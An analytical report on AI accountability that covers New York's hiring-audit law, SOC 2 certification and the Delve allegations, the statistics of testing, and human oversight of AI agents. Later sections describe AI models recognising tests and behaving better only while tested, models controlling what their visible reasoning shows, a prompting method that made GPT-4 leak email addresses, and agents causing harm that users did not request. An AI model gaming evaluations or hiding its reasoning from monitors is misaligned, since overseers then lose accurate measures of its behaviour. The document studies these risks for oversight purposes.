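Most employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the search had missed anything.

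The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as restaurants or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

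It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study does not support this. An employer without a visible audit might

- not use a covered tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be keeping it private;
- have sent its notices by email or post;
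- have put the documents on a page that nobody can find.

Some of these are lawful and others are not, and outsiders cannot tell which are which. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for a lack of evidence that an employer has complied, which is not evidence that it has failed to comply. They could not determine how many of the 391 employers used covered tools and so had to publish audits. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean that nearly all of them had complied. If 200 did, more than 90% would have failed to publish.

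Much of this uncertainty comes from how the city defines a covered tool. The rule covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which means that the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rent the same scoring tool to help decide whom to interview. One gives the score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40%, while the other gives each 50%. Only the first employer clearly needs an audit, even though both use the same software on their applicants. Employers set these weights internally, and the law has no procedure for challenging their descriptions of them.

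Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying during the drafting of the rule. But the final version widened the range of techniques that count as machine learning or AI.

One company said in its reply that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This is the best evidence in these studies that the law changed how an employer hired. Nobody knows whether the company's New York applicants were treated more fairly as a result, because the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

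### The audits that employers kept private

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Some also believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths mark.

An employer has a financial reason to behave this way. Fines for using an unaudited tool can reach at most about $550,000 a year, if the city imposes $1,500 every day. But rejected applicants or a federal agency could use a published ratio of 0.60 to help bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer that breaking Local Law 144 is the safer choice.

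Their data fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. They also learned of an employer that had published an audit with low ratios in two categories and later removed it. The employer may have stopped using the tool, and it did not reply when they asked. But if employers tend to hide bad results, published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

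The interviews call for some caution because auditors benefit from stricter auditing rules, and only 16 of the 42 people the researchers invited took part. Some of the researchers had also worked with organisations that commented on the draft rule. The claim about unpublished audits is still fairly credible, since it reflects badly on the auditors' own customers.

Auditors also said that data was very hard to get. Local Law 144 places its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually runs the software and holds much of the information, and the city could not easily regulate vendors based elsewhere. Auditors therefore had to negotiate with companies that had no legal duty to help them. Auditors also disagreed about who was qualified to do the work, and the city does not approve or license them. Employers or vendors hire the auditors, and in pollution monitoring, letting companies hire their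 own auditors has led to false readings.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 audit reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The search took hundreds of hours, since the city keeps no central collection and some employers had overwritten old audits with new ones.

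At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This is a share of audits, not of ratios, so it can be much higher than the rate of nine low ratios in 386. An audit can easily contain 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, as nine in 386 implies, more than a third of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. The later study also covered far more audits.

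All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern, which is roughly what chance would produce in small groups, but this does not rule out real bias.

Missing information makes the ratios still harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most selected group also has a selection rate of 50%. The first group's ratio is 1.00. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them belonged to the first group and were rejected, that group's actual selection rate would be 50 in 150 and its ratio would be 0.67.

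Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to whichever group is being measured, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are limits on how bad the ratios could be and don't measure how many tools are biased.

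Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The city's rule allows test data when an employer lacks enough real data, but sets no requirements for the test data's quality. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will show little difference between groups, no matter how the tool treats real people.

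Other faults were clear violations or errors. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 of these had a follow-up report from 2024. Employers may have stopped using some of the other tools, or the search may have missed their audits.

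Despite these weaknesses, some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening was "not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various criteria even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed. An employer reading such a report might be less careful about bias than it would have been without an audit.

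### How the city enforced the law

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the then commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said that it had received few complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt summarize it in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law and had produced the near-identical HireVue reports.

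The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers published the results. These are only potential violations, and one company could account for several, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

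The choice of companies was as much of a problem as the quality of the review. All 32 came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works, so the department would not have checked a company that had ignored the law completely.

The department relied on complaints to find other violations, and the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the helpline worked, many violations would go unreported, because the department asks people for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant whose employer never sent a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was involved.

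The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had little ability to find such evidence. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and examine audits more thoroughly. But it would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

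Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more under the law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed. The statute at least partly supports the Comptroller. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and does not require a complaint first, but it gives the department no explicit right to inspect a tool.

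Enforcement may now become tougher. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

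No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by the end of November 2026, though a small fine or private settlement could have gone unnoticed. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found enforcement actions to be rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to ensure employers had fixed the problem.

### Which test failed first?

The earliest failure was that the statute the City Council passed in 2021 set no minimum level of fairness. An employer could comply fully while its software continued to reject one group far more often than another. Enforcement cannot correct this kind of failure, which is known as means–ends decoupling.

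The next failure was in the law's scope. The rule that the department adopted in April 2023 allowed employers to place themselves outside the law by changing how much weight they gave a score, or by describing that weight differently.

The same rule also weakened the check on employers it still covered. An honest auditor can follow its instructions on pooled data, test data or the median and still miss a serious disparity. From July 2023 onwards, the department overlooked most of the potential violations in the audits it reviewed. Penalties then failed too, largely because the department could not penalise violations it had not noticed.

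Local Law 144 makes it unlawful to use a hiring tool without an audit, and a court can order an employer to comply, but the city seems hardly to have used this power. Once an employer has published an audit, the law gives nobody the power to stop a biased tool. The auditor can only report the ratio, and someone would have to bring a case under discrimination law to stop the tool.

Stricter enforcement by itself would probably produce more published audits, which would help researchers and applicants considering a lawsuit. It could also persuade more employers to avoid the audit requirement by giving their software 50% of the weight in a decision instead of 60%. To make the tools fairer, the city would need to close that loophole, require each large employer to publish its own ratios, and make employers justify or fix any tool with a poor result.

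### How much can one city's law show?

No study has measured whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer. Researchers have counted documents, analysed them and interviewed the people who wrote them. The law could have had effects that these methods would not detect. A vendor might have quietly corrected a tool after a bad private audit, or an employer might have decided not to buy one. The law may also have changed nothing, or reassuring audits may have made employers complacent.

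The four studies are also not fully independent of one another. Wright and colleagues call the interview study a companion to their own, and the Comptroller based its findings about violations on companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The studies agree on the main weaknesses, but some of their evidence overlaps, and most of it dates from the law's first 16 months. A better-funded department may be enforcing the law differently now.

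Some of the problems are specific to New York. A city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, and the council gave the job to an agency without expertise or extra money. Other governments can avoid these mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on the companies that supply hiring software as well as those that use it. Illinois demands more than New York does. An Illinois employer cannot comply merely by publishing a bad result, because the state's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

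A pooled average can hide opposite disparities in any city, and in any field where several organisations share one system, such as lending or medical diagnosis. Null compliance is also likely to recur wherever a company decides in private whether a law covers it. The problem is milder under California's SB 53, because only a few companies could plausibly train a model above the law's compute threshold, and the state can ask each of them whether it has.

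The case is weaker evidence against audits in general, because New York let employers decide whether they needed an audit and ignore the result. Audits might work much better if auditors had direct access to the employer's data and employers had to respond to a low ratio, and the city's experience is not evidence against audits of that kind.

A more informative study would directly compare large employers' hiring outcomes in New York with their outcomes in cities without an audit law, since many use the same software in both. If their impact ratios improved in New York after July 2023 but not elsewhere, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would need the employers' own records, including those for tools the employers consider exempt. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

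## Does a certificate or a passed test show how a system will behave?

New York's hiring audits at least measured what the software did, whereas many of the documents that AI companies show to customers describe only how the company is run. A customer who relies on such a document assumes that the controls it describes exist, while one who relies on a test result assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. Either assumption can be wrong while the other is right. A company can have every control it claims and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and false paperwork doesn't necessarily mean that a company's chatbot is harmful.

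### What a certificate attests

The usual document in American business software is a *SOC 2 report*, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. The controls are mostly ordinary precautions, such as securing laptops and running background checks on new staff. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) oversees the scheme. Amy Pawlicki, one of its vice presidents, stresses in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the report is not a certification, because companies do not all go through the same examination. A report can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (roughly, whether a system processes data completely and accurately), so one AI company's report may cover all five while another's covers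 only security.

The company describes its own systems and asserts that the description is fair. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the accountant then gives an opinion on the description, on the design of the controls and, in *Type II* reports, on whether the controls worked. Type II reports cover a limited period, often a few months. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes a security specialist who says a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

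ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. A certificate means that an outside body examined this management system and found that it met the standard. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out that the standard requires organisations to assess and treat AI risks but offers little guidance on how to turn a word like "fairness" into something measurable.

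A certified company could find that its diagnostic software misses 8% of tumours, record its reasons for accepting that risk, and keep its certificate. The certificate would be accurate, but a hospital would be wrong to treat it as evidence of the software's quality.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

For both SOC 2 and ISO 42001, the company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor. It also supplies most of the evidence, such as written policies, screenshots and system records. How the auditor gets this evidence can matter more than the amount.

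Suppose a company handled 500 requests for access to customer data in three months and broke its own rules on 50 of them. An auditor who picks 25 requests at random from the full record has about a 93% chance of finding at least one violation, but may find none if the company picks the 25. The final report could describe either set as a sample of 25 with no further explanation.

Software vendors now often stand between a company and its auditor. They sell tools that help the company organise its evidence, and many also introduce it to an auditor. In Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, the AICPA's ethics staff list contract terms that could compromise the auditor. A vendor might sell the audit as part of a package and set its price, impose a deadline, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor also risks more than one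 client's fee by writing a critical report, because the vendor could send future clients elsewhere.

Accounting firms enrolled in the AICPA's programme must undergo a peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), but a firm that works quickly can sign many reports in that time. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of "Fast and Easy" Threaten SOC Credibility* warned accountants about unrealistic deadlines and vendors that promise favourable results.

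### The Delve allegations

The following month, an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of faking audits on a large scale. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It promised to get companies through SOC 2 and similar examinations in days, and investors valued it at $300 million.

In December 2025, an email told several hundred Delve clients that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver (2026) analysed the leaked files with staff from other client companies. The resulting article, *Delve*, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without proper testing. It also alleges that clients could adopt ready-made evidence with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

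The most widely repeated figure is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical (Chio, 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*). But the count behind it covers only one stock sentence about security software, which DeepDelver found in 493 of the 494 files. Companies that start from the same template will share sentences, so this count alone proves little.

The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports, including the same missing word. Every report stated that certain controls could not be tested because the client had had no event that would trigger them, such as a security incident, a significant change in someone's role or the loss of a customer. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95^259, or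 less than two in a million.

However, the leaked files were drafts. A vendor might put standard conclusions in a draft and expect the auditor to check and replace them. That would be bad practice, but it would not prove that the audit was fake. DeepDelver replies that the conclusions were there before some clients had described their company, and that auditors signed the template unchanged. To settle this, an investigator would need the final reports and the auditors' own records of their tests.

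Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said on 20 March that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It described the ready-made evidence as standard templates. In April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", as quoted in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, the chief executive apologised the next day for operational gaps during rapid growth and announced a new network of auditors. Delve had already offered customers free repeat audits, but neither the offer nor the apology was an admission of fraud.

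DeepDelver is not neutral, because the author's employer lost sales when customers questioned its security, and the author blames Delve. But the author also admits that the employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers about the employer's security. People rarely invent details that reflect badly on themselves, though an anonymous author risks less by including them.

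News outlets have since established some facts about Delve's business, but not whether the audits were fake. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the security certifications of Context AI, whose security incident led to a data breach at the web hosting company Vercel. TechCrunch had earlier reported that Delve also handled certifications for LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many AI models. In March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's software that contained code for stealing passwords.

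These incidents are weak evidence against the certificates. The attackers reached LiteLLM through another company's security scanner, and a business with a genuine SOC 2 report could be breached in the same way. LiteLLM switched to another compliance vendor and now has a new report, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. In late May, Chio, whose company sells software for assessing suppliers, still described the allegations as unproven.

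DeepDelver reports that some large companies among the customers never looked at the SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the evidence behind it, such as the results of a *penetration test*, in which specialists try to break into a system. DeepDelver's employer had paid $6,000 for a package of SOC 2, ISO 27001 (a security standard) and 200 hours of penetration testing, but the article says it received only an automated scan for the testing. Even if the audits had been free, the testing would have cost $30 an hour, which should have made any buyer suspicious.

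### Would a second look catch a copied report?

The sentence "there were no customer terminations" is absurd when it appears in the reports of 259 companies, but it is plausible for any one of them, so a reviewer who opens a single copied report would have no reason to doubt it.

To address this, the AICPA has told peer reviewers since May 2026 that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic, reviewers may compare about five of its reports and look for identical tests, sample sizes and risk assessments. The AICPA considers the work a breach of professional standards if these are identical because the firm did not design its work around each client's risks.

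This seems likely to catch crude copying. It would not catch a firm that tested nothing but varied the wording, which AI now makes easy. To catch that, reviewers would have to trace some conclusions back to the original evidence. The AICPA has also proposed updates to the criteria accountants use, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but better criteria do not help if nobody applies them.

No one knows how many SOC 2 reports are unreliable. Pawlicki says most companies hire credible accountants and most accounting firms use the new tools properly. She may well be right, but she gives no figures, and the AICPA represents the accountants who sell these reports.

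### What 300 clean trials can show

Even an honest certificate does not show how an AI system will behave. Tests measure behavior more directly, but they cover only a small sample of the situations the system will meet.

Suppose a developer runs 300 test conversations with a customer-service chatbot, and it never reveals another customer's data. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of failing in any conversation, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

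(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, in which the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n* after *n* trials without a failure. For 300 trials, that is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. If a million people each use the chatbot once, the clean test is compatible with roughly 10,000 failures.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
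|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 1% figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, so the chatbot may fail far less often, or never. But a developer who wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a million uses needs three million clean trials, and someone or something has to check each of them correctly.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they rarely are. Suppose all 300 were in English, but 5% of real conversations are in other languages, where the chatbot fails 40% of the time. Its overall failure rate would be at least 2%, or 20,000 in a million, which is twice the supposed upper limit. More tests in English would never reveal the failures in other languages. Attackers make matters worse by searching for whatever the testers left out.

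### Average, best and worst performance

Conditions can change a result completely. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the text that the model was working with and then tried to make it reveal them. They varied how much encouragement the model got:

| Examples of a model revealing an address | Share of trials in which the address leaked |
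|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 51% |
| Three | 84% |

A tester who ran only the first version would have reported a perfect score. The average score across the three versions is 45%, which is also misleading because it hides how easily the model's protection collapses. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system by its worst result, which gives this model an E, the lowest grade.

The model is long out of date, and all three work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, so the figures are useful mainly as an illustration. Another strength of their scheme is that it lists three ways personal data can leak and marks one, leakage between customers, as having no test yet. An ordinary test report would show only the tests that someone ran, and readers might assume that the rest was fine.

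A model can also give different answers when someone repeats a question or rewords it slightly. A tester who asks each question only once will not notice this.

Single-try test scores can make a model look more dependable than it is. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it would score about 97% on a single-try test but give five right answers in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97^5). In practice, mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the drop smaller.

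The purpose of the test determines which of these figures matters. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon should look for its best performance, since one success may be enough. A bank that lets a model answer customers needs to know the model's worst performance. A high score on an ordinary benchmark should reassure the bank only if the model performs about as well every time.

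### When a model recognises the test

Software can also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers programmed this deliberately. An AI model might learn to recognize a test and behave differently during it without anyone intending this, since test questions are often tidier or stranger than real ones.

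Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, and more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that wrong figure.

Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. The finding is about training and does not show that GLM-5.3 cheats on tests. But a model that can reason about the purpose of its training could plausibly reason about the purpose of a test too.

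Testers can sometimes tell whether a model has recognized a test by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, which might include a remark that the situation looks artificial. This method is becoming less dependable. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Written reasoning that does not mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognize one.

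### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

A failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. The 51% result for GPT-4-0314 showed that the fault existed, whatever other tests might have missed. Developers sometimes act on such findings, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Passing a test also provides some evidence of how a system will behave. If a chatbot failed in 5% of conversations like those in the test, the chance of it getting through 300 trials without a failure would be about two in ten million. A developer who sees that result can therefore rule out frequent failures under those conditions. This makes a small test good at catching gross faults and showing whether an update has made a system worse. But it is misleading for a company to present 300 clean trials as proof that a system is safe for a million users.

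Tests would be more informative if independent testers had better access. A tester who works only through a developer's public interface may never test the product that customers use, which has its own instructions, filters and connections to other software. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that, in their experience as auditors, deployed systems behave differently from models in benchmarks. If testers could choose their own conditions without telling the developer in advance, the developer would find it harder to prepare a system for the test. With access to real usage records, testers could also imitate real conversations more closely, which should make a test harder for the model to recognise.

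Outside testers would still need protection from the pressures that affect accountants. If the developer pays them, sets their deadline and can refuse to hire them again, access alone will not make them independent. A regulator or a group of customers could choose the testers instead, and the developer could pay into a common fund that covers the testers' fees.

Testing after release solves some problems that preparation cannot. Suppose the chatbot's operator picks 3,000 of its million conversations at random and has people check them. A failure rate of 1% would produce about 30 failures in the sample. A rate of 0.1% would produce about three, with a 5% chance of finding none, by the rule of three. The sample would include languages and odd requests that the developer had not thought of. The model would also have no artificial test to recognise, because the conversations are real.

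The main drawback of checking real conversations is that people have already suffered any failures the checkers find. This is tolerable for a chatbot that sometimes quotes the wrong delivery date, but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, where the first failure could be the disaster. Tests before release therefore remain necessary, however incomplete they are. Checking real conversations also raises privacy problems, and it protects later users only if someone can change or withdraw the system once failures are found.

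## Can the people assigned to oversee a system change what it does?

Laws and company policies often address doubts about an AI system by assigning people to review, correct or stop it. This is called *human oversight*. The EU's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems, and many organisations already have an employee confirm a refusal, diagnosis or payment before it takes effect.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, a reviewer who approves everything contributes nothing, however senior or well trained. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

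### What a reviewer needs

A hypothetical caseworker checks benefit claims that software has flagged as fraudulent. The agency suspends payment on each claim unless she objects. To stop a wrongful suspension, she needs five things, and each can be missing:

- *Information.* If her screen shows only a risk score of 87, she has nothing to compare it with. She needs the software's reasons, or facts about the claimant that the software lacked.
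- *Competence.* She may know the benefit rules well but not know that the software often confuses people who share an address.
- *Time.* If she has to clear 120 claims in a seven-hour day, she has three and a half minutes for each.
- *Authority.* If only her manager can lift a suspension, her objection is just a recommendation.
- *Willingness to disagree.* If she must write a page to justify every objection and nothing to justify agreeing, she will probably object less often than she should.

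If each of the five conditions holds for 80% of the wrongful suspensions, and the conditions are independent, all five hold for only 33% of them (0.8^5). In practice the conditions probably fail together, since an understaffed office tends to be short of both time and training, so the true share could be higher. But an office that does fairly well on every condition can still miss many of the errors.

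The AI Act covers some of these conditions. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act sets no minimum time for a decision, so the caseworker could have every qualification it requires and still have only three and a half minutes to decide.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A person may follow bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This can happen to diligent people too. If the software is right about 98 claims in 100, a caseworker who investigates all of them will reach the software's answer 98 times. She gets little reward for the effort, and her backlog grows.

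Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but awareness may not help much. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

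People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*: rejecting a machine's advice when they would do better to follow it. The same reviewer can make both mistakes. It matters whether reviewers reject bad advice more often than good advice, because a reviewer who overrides the software at random removes some errors and adds others.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real applicants for a job or a loan. The job was adding up numbers, and the loan was a small sum that the borrower could repay or keep. The professionals earned more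 if they chose applicants who added well or repaid generously.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group decided without AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

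The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

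The professionals ignored most of the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This result is more troubling for oversight than obedience would be, because the professionals passed on the AI's bias even though they mostly disregarded its advice.

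The payments may have influenced the result. Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did, so they had a financial reason not to correct the discriminatory AI. But real employers create similar pressures. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well.

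### Approving an AI agent's actions

Reviewers of AI agents face a different problem, the number of decisions they must make. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

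Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. About 48% of users have settings that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than real users do. Judging reviewers requires knowing which requests they reject.

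Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous commands when asked for permission to run them. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

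These figures make it possible to estimate what the approvals are worth. Assume that a developer answers 200 requests a day for 50 working days, that one in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the developer performs like the average tester:

| | Over 50 working days |
|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 |
| Requests rejected, at 3% | 300 |
| Dangerous commands | 10 |
| Dangerous commands rejected, at 13.6% | 1 or 2 |
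| Time spent, at 5 seconds a request | 14 hours |
| Time spent, at 1 minute a request | 167 hours |

The developer rejects 300 requests, but only one or two of those rejections stop anything dangerous. Reading each request for a full minute might catch more, but it would take over 40% of an eight-hour day and remove much of the reason for using an agent. The times and the share of dangerous commands are assumptions, but the calculation shows why telling developers to be more careful is unlikely to work.

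Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had rejected. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the agent, which is more useful to customers when it runs without interruption. The testers' own code was also not at risk, and they might have read more carefully if it had been. Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors automated review, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may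 have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks. Some rejections surely concern taste or misunderstood instructions rather than safety, but they show that people will disagree with an agent when the decision is large enough to think about and they have an opinion on it.

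### Can a weak reviewer be worse than none?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm when oversight doesn't work. He cites evidence that people mostly cannot perform the checks these policies assign to them. Yet the policies allow algorithms that would otherwise look too risky or unfair, on the grounds that a person reviews them. In his view, the reviewer makes the algorithm seem legitimate without making it safer, and attention shifts from the officials who chose it to the employee who operates it.

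Whether Green is right about a particular rule depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a benefits algorithm makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year and its reviewers catch 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewers prevent 136 errors, which is worthwhile. If the agency got permission only because it promised human review, the rule has let through 864 errors that the algorithm would not otherwise have made. (The staff who would have decided these claims by hand would have made mistakes too, so the net harm may be smaller.)

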